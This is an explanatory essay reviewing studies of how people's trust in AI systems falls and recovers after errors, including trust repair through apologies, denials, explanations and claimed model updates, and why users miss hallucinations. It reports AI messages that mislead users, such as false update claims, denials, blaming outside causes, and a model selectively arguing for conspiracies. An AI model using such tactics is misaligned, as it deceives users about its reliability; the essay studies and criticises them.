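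The number of errors can't explain the whole pattern. Drivers fully regained their trust after two failures, while people in the trivia experiment regained theirs slowly after one. In the betting experiment, the gap in bets didn't close even for people who had seen only one confidently wrong answer, although that gap was small enough to be due to chance.

The AI's accuracy after its mistakes may matter more. The car and the trivia model made no further mistakes, but the AI in the betting experiment went back to being right only 70% of the time. Suppose someone expects 70% accuracy and gives that expectation as much weight as 10 observed answers. Her estimate is still 70% after ten answers at that accuracy, falls to 56% after five wrong ones, and reaches only 65% after 45 more at the usual accuracy. She is updating correctly, but the AI has had no unusually good run to offset the bad one.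 The benchmark therefore explains why recovery would be incomplete. But her shortfall still shrinks from 14 points to 5, and the benchmark doesn't explain why the gap in bets did not shrink at all.

Drivers could also see the fault end when the car straightened up, whereas a right answer to one trivia question doesn't show that whatever made the model fail on another has been fixed. Ebinger and colleagues also told drivers that each drive used a different version of the system, which may have encouraged them to see the swerves as a temporary fault. Trust can reasonably return quickly when the user thinks a fault has ended, as in the earlier example of a chatbot that might be broken. But a second swerve followed the first by a few minutes, so drivers had some reason to expect a third.

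Misleading confidence may have made trust harder to regain in the betting experiment, where participants had little else to judge the AI's answers by. After several confident errors, another confident answer gives little reassurance until the outcome is known. None of these experiments tested whether people regain trust faster after hesitant errors than after confident ones.

Whether trust returns also depends on people's alternatives to the AI. A driver who keeps control of the car can't watch videos, and the firefighters couldn't put out some fires alone. In the betting experiment, people could just bet less. The alternative can also fail, which gives people a reason to return to the AI. Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* describes an analysis of 221,000 insulin-dosing decisions by patients who could use an algorithm or their own judgement. Patients increased their use of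 the algorithm after their own mistakes by more than they reduced it after the algorithm's mistakes. Participants in the betting experiment had no other source of answers whose mistakes could give them a reason to return to the AI.

A longer experiment might have found more recovery. The betting experiment took less than seven minutes on average, so its 45 later answers took less time than the 11 minutes of normal driving. Its researchers point out that people often use real systems in bursts, and that a gap between uses might weaken strong feelings of trust or mistrust. Trust that stays low through one short session could recover by the next day, but the researchers reported no follow-up on a later day for any of the five experiments.

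The experiments differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. The strongest candidates are the quality of later performance and a visible end to the fault, since either gives users a good reason to trust the system more. Researchers could test them by giving everyone the same task and errors, then varying only how well the system works afterwards or whether it shows that the fault is over.

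### Ratings, reliance and skill

After a system starts working well again, users can recover in three ways that don't always happen together. They can rate their trust in the system as highly as before, rely on it as much as before, and regain their skill at telling its good answers from its bad ones.

In the betting experiment, people who had seen five confidently wrong answers regained much of their skill at judging answers but not their willingness to bet. After question 40 they judged 90% of answers correctly, almost as many as the control group, but their average bet was still about half the 10-cent maximum. Each bet could win or lose the same amount, so someone who is right 90% of the time earns the most, on average, by betting the full 10 cents.

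The opposite combination, in which trust returns but people are no better at predicting failures, is more dangerous. The drivers' trust and monitoring both returned to normal, but the results don't show that the drivers had become better at predicting when the car would swerve. If they hadn't, they could have been as unprepared for another swerve as they were for the first. Webb and colleagues argue that a "good enough" level of trust may be a more realistic aim than full restoration, and may also avoid overtrust.

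A rise in reliance after an error doesn't always mean that trust has recovered. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller asked people to forecast a river's water level and decide how high to stack sandbags. In each of ten rounds, the 87 participants in the final sample made a first forecast, saw advice labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert, could change their answer, and then learned the true water level. The advice was very bad in the first round, when following it would have cost them 30% of their starting tokens, and good in the other nine.

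The researchers found no evidence that the bad forecast reduced participants' use of the algorithm's advice more than their use of the human's. Over the later rounds, their use of the algorithm's advice grew more than their use of the human's. Across the experiment, the average weight of advice was 0.40 for the algorithm and 0.31 for the human.

But the error came in the first round, so we don't know how much weight participants would have given either adviser before seeing it fail. There was also no comparison group whose adviser avoided the error. Participants may therefore have used the advice more over time because they were regaining trust after the mistake, or only because they were getting to know a good adviser. Each round, they also saw the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, so they had more evidence than their own ten rounds provided.

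### Why experiments may overstate recovery

In all these experiments, people kept receiving evidence after the error. The trivia participants had to rate every answer, the bettors learned the outcome of every question, and the firefighters needed their robot. Drivers could switch the automation off, but they stayed in the simulator with it for the rest of the drive. Outside an experiment, the quiz writer can close her chatbot after a bad answer and never open it again, in which case she won't find out if it improves.

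Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this kind of problem the *hot-stove effect*, after a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids all stove lids, including cold ones. People tend to repeat choices that have worked and avoid those that haven't. They discover their mistake when they overrate an option, because they keep choosing it, but not when they underrate one, because they avoid it and learn nothing more. So people end up underrating some options even if they interpret everything they see correctly.

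Suppose 1,000 people each ask a chatbot ten questions. The chatbot is right 80% of the time, but they don't know that, and each person judges it by how many of its ten answers were right. Those who get fewer than seven right answers stop using it.

About 121 of the 1,000 people happen to see enough wrong answers that they stop using the chatbot, believing on average that it is right 57% of the time. About 107 others get ten right answers out of ten and think it is perfect, but they keep using it and soon see it make mistakes. If the developer then raises its accuracy to 95%, the 879 people who stayed will eventually notice, but the 121 who left will still believe it is right about 57% of the time because they no longer see its answers.

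In an experiment that made all 1,000 people continue, average belief would eventually reach 95%, which would look like a complete recovery. If people were free to leave, the average would level off at about 90%. Even that figure would be misleading, because it would combine people who had fully recovered with people who hadn't recovered at all. A company that surveyed only its current users would miss the second group.

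Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* proves that this bias arises even when people keep using an option but use it less after forming a low opinion of it. It also shows that most Bayesian learners in this situation underestimate the option's value. Using a system less also slows recovery. Suppose the quiz writer expected 95% accuracy and needs 19 right answers to regain her trust after an error. If she asks 20 questions a week, her trust could recover within a week. If the error makes her cut back to two a week, recovery will take almost ten weeks, even if every answer is right.

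However, some ways of relying less on a system produce more evidence about it. If the quiz writer keeps asking the chatbot but checks each answer in an encyclopedia, she will learn faster how accurate the chatbot is than when she copied answers unchecked. The review *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* notes that the hot-stove effect depends partly on whether people learn what would have happened had they chosen differently. The quiz writer could also learn this if a search engine showed her an AI answer beside the page she had decided to trust. The drivers' extra monitoring also gave them evidence, because they could see that the car was staying in its lane.

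The hot-stove effect may also depend on what people are trying to achieve. In *The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026), people repeatedly drew balls from two bags with identical contents, after seeing draws designed to make one bag seem better. When participants could win points, the false impression didn't last. In a second experiment, where participants tried to avoid losses, their choices and estimates showed signs of a lasting bias. Drawing balls from bags is very different from using AI, so the finding may not carry over. If it does, someone who uses a chatbot mainly to avoid embarrassing mistakes may hold on to an unfairly bad impression longer than someone who uses it to find good ideas.

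For high-stakes decisions, users may get too little evidence to judge a system even if they never stop using it. *Is your machine better than you?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a person who supervises a machine and can overrule it. For example, if a doctor rejects a machine's recommendation to take a biopsy, there may be no tissue result to show which of them was right. Under some conditions in the model, the supervisor fails to learn whether the machine makes better decisions. A doctor who keeps overruling a better machine might therefore have nothing against algorithms in general, and might change her mind if she could see the missing results.

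Waiting longer before giving up on a system reduces the hot-stove effect. If the 1,000 chatbot users had asked 20 questions before deciding, and still required 70% right answers, about 87 would have left instead of 121. But Denrell and March point out that such patience also keeps people using options that really are bad. If the chatbot had been right only half the time, most of the 1,000 would have gotten about ten wrong answers before leaving, instead of five.

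## What apologies, explanations and other repairs achieve

Trust can recover through good performance alone, but designers can also have a system respond to its mistake. *Trust repair* is any attempt to restore trust after an error, such as an apology or a promise. Most of the repairs researchers test come from studies of how people regain each other's trust.

### What each repair is meant to change

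Suppose the quiz writer's chatbot has given her the wrong year for a treaty. Its developer could have it respond in any of these ways:

| Repair | What the chatbot might tell her | Belief the repair is meant to change |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | It is sorry about the wrong year | Whether the system, or its maker, means well |
| Denial | It was not at fault | Whether the error should count against the system |
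| Explanation | It confused two calendars | Why the error happened, and so when to expect another |
| Promise | It will be more careful with dates | How well the system will do in future |
| Blaming an outside cause | An encyclopedia it used had the wrong year | Whether the system lacks ability |
| Showing a correction | Its developer has fixed the fault | Whether the fault still exists |

A user learns very little about a chatbot's accuracy from an apology, because the chatbot can apologize for every mistake and keep making them. She learns more from a true explanation. If the chatbot's mistakes are in dates that depend on the calendar, for example, she can check those dates and leave the rest.

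Researchers often measure how a repair affects three separate beliefs about the system: its *ability* (whether it can do the job), *benevolence* (whether it acts in the user's interest) and *integrity* (whether it keeps to principles the user accepts).

### What an apology restores

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, had 30 students work with a four-legged robot on tasks from a building site. In one task it fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in a store. After a success, the robot showed a happy face on its screen. After a failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Students rated their trust from 0 to 100:

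| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

The robot did no useful work between its failure and its apology, so better performance can't explain the recovery in trust. But every student received the apology, so we can't tell how much their trust would have risen anyway as their annoyance faded.

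Most of the recovered trust concerned the robot's manner rather than its competence. In the fetching task, ratings of its friendliness and communication recovered to the high 70s, higher than they had started. Ratings of its competence and consistency had fallen to the low 50s and recovered only to the low 60s. This is a sensible response to an apology, which is better evidence of manners than of skill.

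Trust is harder to repair after repeated mistakes. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert in which 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes. The robot responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. After the third mistake, none of these fully restored its perceived trustworthiness.

Fully restoring trust might have been worse. By the Bayesian benchmark, someone who expected 80% accuracy needs to see 12 successes to make up for three errors, and an apology can't replace those successes. A robot that promises to do better and then errs again also gives people a reason to doubt its next promise.

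People seem to want chatbots to explain their mistakes as well as apologize for them. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Fowler, Gill and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to compare rote, empathic and explanatory apologies. Participants generally preferred the explanatory ones, but had no clear preference when the mistake was a hallucination. The apology people prefer won't necessarily restore their trust, let alone help them spot the next error.

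### Repair when the AI knows more than the user

People often consult an AI on subjects they know little about, so they can't tell whether it has improved. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) recreated this problem with 300 people, who judged whether an AI had labelled pictures correctly. Half of them saw shapes and half saw animals. Some pictures were easy to recognise, such as a circle or a cat, but others showed invented shapes or obscure animals, such as the markhor.

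The AI correctly labelled 80% of the first ten pictures, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Nobody told participants which labels were right. Before the last ten pictures, the AI apologised, denied responsibility, promised to improve, said its model had been updated, or said nothing.

Trust fell by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale during the bad run. The table compares trust after the last ten pictures in the groups that received a message with trust in the group that received none. The figures are calculated from the differences between groups that Pareek and colleagues report.

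| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The model update did significantly better than silence, denial or a promise, and the apology did significantly better than denial. The researchers conclude that apologising effectively restored trust, but they report no significant difference between an apology and silence. With 30 people per group in each task, a real benefit from apologising would have been easy to miss.

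After the update message, trust ended higher than it had been after the first ten pictures, although the AI was equally accurate on the first ten and the last ten. People who believe that a new model has replaced a faulty one can reasonably disregard the old model's errors and return to their original level of trust, but the last ten pictures gave them no evidence for going beyond it. The AI was simulated and had not been updated, and a company could issue the same message without improving its product.

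Denial probably failed because participants could see that the AI had mislabelled familiar pictures. Some thought the AI was being deceptive, and one asked who was to blame if the AI wasn't. Denial might work more often, and so be more dangerous, when users can't recognise the error, but the experiment didn't test this.

Participants used the familiar pictures to judge the AI on the unfamiliar ones. The odds that they would accept its label for an unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times as high if it had just labelled a familiar one correctly. Yet they were right about the unfamiliar labels only about half the time, no better than chance.

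### Errors and deliberate choices

An honest explanation can also reduce trust. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), Kox, Hennekens and colleagues had 44 students follow a partner on two simulated military missions. The partner, a human soldier for half of the students and a robot for the rest, was supposed to steer them around explosives, but on each mission one went off a few metres ahead of them.

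On one mission, the partner admitted having given bad advice and explained that its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. On the other, it explained that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time, and that it knew this had put the student in danger. Students rated the partner from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Belief | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
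|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sensor | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Weak sensor | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Weak sensor | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Quickest route | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Quickest route | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Quickest route | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When students learned that their partner had knowingly exposed them to danger, they thought it even less benevolent than they had just after the explosion. This was true for both human and robot partners. In her doctoral thesis, *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, Kox (2025) points out that soldiers might judge the choice less harshly than students did, because they might put the mission first.

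The choice explanation may have worked even though it lowered trust. Students learned from it that their partner had put speed ahead of their safety, which is useful to know when deciding whether to keep following the partner. A message that made them forget this would have restored their trust but left them worse informed.

The rise in ability ratings after the other explanation is harder to justify, because a robot whose sensor is too weak to detect one explosive will probably miss the next. Kox and colleagues suggest that students gave the robot credit for recognising its failure, or blamed the sensor rather than the robot. But blaming the sensor doesn't justify a higher rating, since anyone walking behind the robot depends on its sensor too. Students also received an explanation on every mission, so part of the rise may be due only to the passing of time since the explosion.

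### Taking the blame or shifting it

Most research favours systems that accept blame. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, a small online study of 37 people, participants thought AI agents that apologised sincerely and took the blame were more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors than agents that blamed others. *AI Apology*, a review by Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), also found that results mostly favour self-blame and that denial does worst, but it suggests that naming the correct cause may matter too.

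The best way for an AI to apologize may depend on how human it seems. Taenyun Kim and Song tested this in *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* with 193 people who made imaginary stock market investments on an AI's advice. According to Pareek and colleagues, accepting blame worked better for a human-like agent, while blaming an outside cause worked better for a machine-like one.

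A 2026 study also found an advantage for blaming external causes. *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary by the company OwnYourAI of the study of the same name, describes two experiments in which an AI or a human expert gave several accurate estimates and then made a large error. Participants judged either weight, which has a right answer, or attractiveness, which doesn't. Depending on the group, the adviser didn't apologize, apologized without giving a cause, or apologized and gave an internal or external cause.

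After the error and apology, people reduced the weight they gave to advice by an average of 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human. Their stated confidence in the advice did not fall significantly more for the AI than for the human. This may help explain why Han and Ko, who measured ratings and intentions, found no extra penalty for an AI adviser.

An apology alone from the AI did not significantly restore reliance or confidence. In the weight task, an apology that blamed an outside cause restored more reliance than one that blamed the AI itself. The company's summary attributes this to a belief that an AI's competence is fixed. If people think an AI can't learn from its mistakes, an apology that blames the AI gives them little reason to expect a better estimate next time.

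But the "outside" cause in this study was that the data given to the AI had not included similar images, which many users would call a limitation of the AI. In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, Chen, Luo and Yin (2025) instead treat an AI that attributes a failure to inaccurate data as *accepting* responsibility. They reserve outside causes for things such as human interference. Their experiment with 512 people varied where an AI doctor placed the blame for a failed online consultation, whether it offered information or emotional support, and whether it seemed human-like.

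So two studies can appear to disagree about whether an AI should accept blame only because they classified bad data differently. The explanation about missing images may also have worked because it was informative. It implies that the AI will do better on images like those it was trained on, and that people should be careful with other kinds.

### An AI that corrects an expert in front of a client

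A system can also show a correction before an error does any harm. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the correction exposes somebody else's mistake. Their 157 participants played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In half of the groups, the adviser at first failed to notice that a course was invalid. Depending on the group, the adviser then found the problem in a rule book, found it by consulting an AI, or had an AI point it out automatically. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

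Participants still trusted the adviser less if they had seen the error. They were also less willing to use the adviser again, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Who or what caught errors | No error | Error caught and corrected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 6.36 | 4.39 | −1.97 |
| AI, when the adviser consulted it | 6.10 | 4.89 | −1.21 |
| AI, automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | −0.61 |

The penalty looked smaller when an AI was involved, but the differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant. The experiment was too small to detect an effect that was less than medium-sized.

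Clients' trust in the AI did not rise significantly after it caught the error. Kim and colleagues suggest that clients hold the human adviser responsible and see the AI's contribution as a routine procedure. A simpler explanation is that one correct answer is weak evidence of accuracy. Under the benchmark, a client who is equally sure that both are 80% accurate should lower her estimate of the adviser four times as much as she raises her estimate of the AI. Clients could therefore reasonably lose more trust in the adviser than they gain in the AI, even if they treat people and machines alike.

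An adviser who lets clients see the AI's corrections may lose their trust while giving better advice. This gives advisers an incentive to hide the corrections, which would protect their reputations but deprive clients of evidence they could use to judge whose advice to follow.

### Whether repaired trust is deserved

Trust repair can restore trust without improving the system. The building-site robot gained trust by apologising, before it had done anything else right. People rated the military robot's ability higher after it admitted to having a weak sensor. If a system is as likely to fail as before, a successful repair may make people stop checking it soon after they have learned that they need to.

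The objection is strongest when companies choose repairs by how well they win users back. OwnYourAI advises companies to compare apologies by testing them on real users and measuring how much reliance and confidence each one restores. A comforting falsehood could score higher on those measures than an honest warning. According to the same summary, the researchers accept that an AI might be allowed to blame an outside cause for its own fault in some settings, such as when a navigation aid needs to keep its user calm. But a driver who wrongly believes that her navigation aid works has no reason to look for another route.

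Trust repair can still be justified when people have overreacted. Suppose the quiz writer's chatbot is 80% accurate, and one wrong date lowers her estimate of its accuracy from 80% to 40%. An apology that brings her estimate back to 80% makes it correct, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Kox similarly argues that the aim should be calibrated trust, not the most trust possible, and that repair is worth studying for people who trust a system too little. But an apology goes to everyone who sees the error, including people who already trusted the system too much.

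An accurate explanation can help both groups by showing them *where* to trust the system. Suppose the quiz writer asks the chatbot 100 questions and it gets 20 wrong. Fifteen of those errors are among the 25 questions about early dates, where it confuses two calendars. She has time to check 25 answers, and checking always gives her the right one.

| What she does | Errors she corrects | Errors left in the quiz |
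|---|---|---|
| Accepts an apology and checks nothing | 0 | 20 |
| Loses trust and checks 25 answers at random | 5 on average | 15 on average |
| Learns about the calendars and checks the 25 early dates | 15 | 5 |

This is the strongest case for explaining a system's limits, which Han and Ko recommend over simply acknowledging an error. But the explanation has to be true. If a chatbot said it made mistakes about calendars when most of its errors were about rivers, a user would check its answers about calendars and feel safer about the rest, including those about rivers. A language model's account of its own mistake can itself be a hallucination, so developers would do better to base such explanations on tests of where the model fails.

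Developers can also warn users before anything goes wrong. In an earlier experiment that Kox describes, people generally trusted an agent more, and lost less trust after bad advice, when it stated how certain it was (for example, 80% certain that it had detected danger). Stating a level of certainty helps people decide when to rely on the agent only if that level matches how often the agent is right.

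Few of these experiments can show whether a repair improved calibration. Naderi, Kox and Kim and their respective colleagues based their main findings on ratings, and Kim's study measured intended rather than actual future use. The 2026 apology study measured reliance by how much weight participants gave to advice, but giving it more weight is an improvement only if the advice is good enough to justify it. Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, conclude that telling users about a failure, whether early or late, is important for calibrating trust.

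Pareek and colleagues came closest to a direct test because they recorded whether people accepted correct labels and rejected wrong ones. However, they compared the apology, denial, promise and update only by their effects on trust ratings, which could miss the main benefit of a good explanation. The quiz writer who now checks only the early dates may rate her trust in the chatbot the same as before, even though her quiz has 5 errors instead of 20.

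## Why users miss AI errors and what missed errors do to trust

A chatbot can apologise only for an error that somebody has noticed, and many errors never get that far. If nobody tells the quiz writer that an answer is wrong, she will normally catch the error only by doing four things:

1. She looks at the answer closely enough to take in what it claims.
2. She knows enough to doubt it.
3. She checks it against another source.
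4. She believes the other source over the chatbot.

A user misses a chatbot's error if she fails to take in the wrong answer, doubt it, check it, or believe the check, so her detection rate is the four success rates multiplied together. Suppose she takes in 90% of the wrong answers, doubts 40% of those, checks half of the ones she doubts, and believes the check 90% of the time. She catches 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 16%, of the errors. Checking every answer she doubts would double that to 32%, but she would still miss most errors because she never doubted them.

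Some users can catch an AI's error without going through every step. A historian who already knows a date doesn't have to look it up, and someone who checks every answer doesn't have to doubt it first.

### Complacency and automation bias

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied how people stop monitoring automation for errors. Participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunctions the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than those with the alternating one.

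Yet when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. They missed failures when other tasks competed for their attention, which researchers call *complacency*. People doing three tasks at once have to neglect something, and a system that always behaves the same way is an obvious candidate, so the term sounds harsher than the behavior deserves. The system with alternating reliability may have kept people alert because its less reliable periods reminded them that it could fail.

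*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, links complacency to automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for information. Automation bias can lead people to fail to act because the aid gave no warning, or to follow a recommendation that is wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey trace both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. They found both problems in experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't cure complacency and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

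A pilot may go ten minutes without looking at a gauge, but a chatbot user nearly always reads the answer she asked for. When she is inattentive, she is more likely to skim the answer for its gist and miss a wrong date in the middle of a paragraph.

Even close attention may not be enough to catch an AI's errors. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2025) measured people's visual attention while they looked at pictures that an AI had supposedly classified. Wrong classifications reduced people's attentional capacity, roughly the amount of visual information they could process in a given time, but the researchers found no sign that this effect helped people judge whether the classifications were right. How people divided their attention between pictures depended on how hard the pictures were to categorise, not on whether the AI's label was correct.

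### Why rare errors are harder to catch

As a system becomes more accurate, its remaining errors become harder to catch, partly because checking so rarely turns anything up. If the quiz writer's chatbot is right 80% of the time, one check in five finds an error. If it is right 99% of the time, she has an 82% chance of finding nothing in 20 checks, and she may well then decide that checking isn't worth her time.

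Her doubts also become a worse guide, just as a chatbot's flags do when real errors are rare. Say she doubts 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and the chatbot answers 1,000 questions:

| Chatbot's accuracy | Wrong answers she doubts | Right answers she doubts | Share of her doubts that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| 95% | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| 99% | 6 | 99 | 6% |

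She is equally good at spotting errors in all three rows. But with the most accurate chatbot, 94% of her doubts lead her to check an answer that was correct. If she sensibly starts ignoring her weaker doubts, she will catch a smaller share of the errors.

She is still better off with the more accurate chatbot, at least if the errors are equally serious. She misses 80 errors when the chatbot is 80% accurate, but at 99% it makes only ten in total, so she would miss at most ten even if she stopped checking.

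The 1993 experiment supports this argument only indirectly, since it found a difference between constant and alternating reliability. It suggests that people watch a system less when its behaviour stays the same, as it appears to when errors are very rare.

### Knowing enough to doubt

In April 2026 an academic asked the chatbot Claude to summarise a research paper, and it replied that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was about poetry workshops on environmental change and had nothing to do with memory. Illingworth (2026), the academic in question, tells the story in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* and admits to catching the error only because they had written the paper. The summary was well written, and such an exact figure made it seem that somebody had already checked it.

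Most readers have to rely on whether an answer sounds right. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested how well that works with 419 people. Each person read 18 answers to general questions. Six were true, six contained a minor falsehood and six a major one. For example, one question asked what colour the sun is when seen from space. The true answer was white, the minor falsehood was pale violet, and the major one was neon green, which space agencies were supposedly keeping secret. About half of the participants also saw a warning beside every answer that it might contain inaccurate information. Everyone rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5:

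| | True answers | Minor falsehoods | Major falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, no warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Average rating, with warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| Falsehoods detected, no warning | – | 25% | 48% |
| Falsehoods detected, with warning | – | 32% | 57% |

The warning made people somewhat better at detecting falsehoods without making them more suspicious of true answers, but they still missed about two thirds of the minor falsehoods. A general warning that something may be wrong can make people read more carefully, but it doesn't give them the facts they need to spot an error, such as what colour the sun is.

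Nahar and colleagues describe the detection rates without a warning as at or below chance. That may be too harsh, because the scale let people choose a rating in the middle. Minor falsehoods received an average rating only slightly above the midpoint, so many people who failed to detect one may have been unsure rather than fooled.

People could be better or worse at detecting errors in ordinary use than in this study. The falsehoods came from GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, which the researchers had asked to make things up. Some were cartoonish, and a current model's accidental errors may be much harder to spot. Participants were also rating every answer for accuracy, and two thirds of the answers were false. Someone using a chatbot to plan a quiz is focused on a different task and encounters far fewer falsehoods.

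Some knowledge of the subject may not help users much in spotting errors. In *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination*, a 2026 study from Radboud University, readers passed a quiz on the subject but still missed most of the false statements. A person can pass a quiz without knowing the particular fact that a chatbot gets wrong, whereas Illingworth knew exactly what was in the paper.

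Relying on AI may also weaken the judgement people need to question it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news items were real or fake and discussing them with an AI. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21% while the AI was helping, but by the fourth week they did 15.3% worse when judging new items alone. The study was small and concerned fake news, so we may not learn much from it about people's ability to spot a chatbot's own mistakes.

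### How a chatbot's manner affects doubt

A conversational style can make a false answer more believable. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person asked it one question and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some replies were highly conversational and others less so, and people trusted the highly conversational ones more.

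Liao and Sundar attribute the result to what they call the *negative machine heuristic*, the belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. The conversational style made this belief less active. If that explanation is right, people became more credulous for a reason unrelated to the claim, since a machine's ability to detect emotions isn't evidence that ginger cures cancer.

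In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult questions and a chatbot that answered half of them wrongly. Participants with a warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often than those with a neutral one.

*Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, reports the opposite effect for politeness. The researchers used a difficult quiz and found that people were less susceptible to hallucinations when the AI was polite. Politeness, warmth and conversational style are different, and a chatbot can be polite without being chatty. So designers can't assume that a rude or robotic chatbot would make people more careful.

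A chatbot's human-like manner can affect how users react even after they notice something wrong. In an online experiment, *Can you imagine?* (Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg, 2025) found that hallucinations reduced people's satisfaction with a chatbot less when it seemed more human. Satisfaction isn't the same as trust, but a user who stays satisfied has less reason to switch to something else.

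### Deciding whether to check

Doubting an AI's answer helps only if people then check it. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants could visit any website or consult another AI, and a browser extension recorded where they went. The questions were so obscure that most people would have needed to look up the answers. For example, when the question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, the chatbot answered the Anopheles mosquito instead of the Champawat tigress.

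Whether people checked a chatbot's answer depended mostly on their own characteristics, such as how much they already trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some checked every time, in some cases because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for a chatbot. Others never saw a need to check. If someone checks 30% of answers and her choices are unrelated to which answers are wrong, she will catch at most about 30% of the errors she didn't already recognise.

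People may also check less because an AI has already given them an answer. Yazan and colleagues cite a medical experiment by Kim and others (2024) in which people with an AI checked significantly less than people without one. Those with the AI who also searched the web agreed with it less blindly, but people with the AI were still less accurate overall than people without it.

A button next to the answer makes checking easier, but many people won't press it. Liao and Sundar gave some participants an optional button for checking the health assistant's claims, and required others to press one before they could continue. A third group saw only a small warning icon, and a fourth had no help. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State University news article, reports that nearly half of those with the optional button used it.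 Trust fell only among people who clicked a button; the icon alone did not lower it.

Part of that fall may reflect who chose to click, since people who were already suspicious had more reason to press an optional button. The compulsory button avoids this problem. However, all participants received false information, so the experiment can't show whether checking would have lowered their trust in a true answer.

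### Checks that mislead

Checking can also mislead people. Yazan and colleagues describe five earlier experiments by Aslett and others in which searching online to evaluate news made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. People with poor digital skills were especially likely to find unreliable pages. In Yazan and colleagues' own experiment, people who consulted another AI tended to give more accurate answers, but people who used ordinary web search did not. This is only a correlation, and people who thought to ask a second AI may have differed in other ways. Two AIs can also share a mistake, particularly if they have learned from the same web pages.

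People can check an AI's claims accurately and still be misled. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that had been told to argue either for or against it. In one of the four experiments, the model was also told to use only accurate claims. When told to argue for the theory under this rule, it sometimes refused or ended up arguing against it, but on average it still raised belief by 4.6 points out of 100. Only 5.9% of its relevant claims were clearly false. It misled people mainly by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, so someone who looked up each claim would have found few errors.

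People did accept corrections when they received them. After the model had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But these participants didn't have to find the correction themselves or work out which source to believe. If the quiz writer finds a web page that contradicts her chatbot, she may reasonably wonder whether the page is wrong.

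### How a missed error can raise trust

A missed error can raise a user's trust if she counts the wrong answer as a success. In the earlier example, one visible error lowered the quiz writer's estimate of her chatbot's accuracy from 80% to 73%. If she had counted that wrong answer as a success, her estimate would have risen to 82%.

With enough experience, someone who counts every unquestioned answer as a success will come to believe in an accuracy of

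apparent accuracy = 1 − d·(1 − r)

where r is the system's true accuracy and d is her detection rate. The table applies this to three chatbots:

| Chatbot | True accuracy | Share of errors she detects | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes obvious errors | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Makes some plausible errors | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Makes mostly plausible errors | 80% | 16% | 97% |

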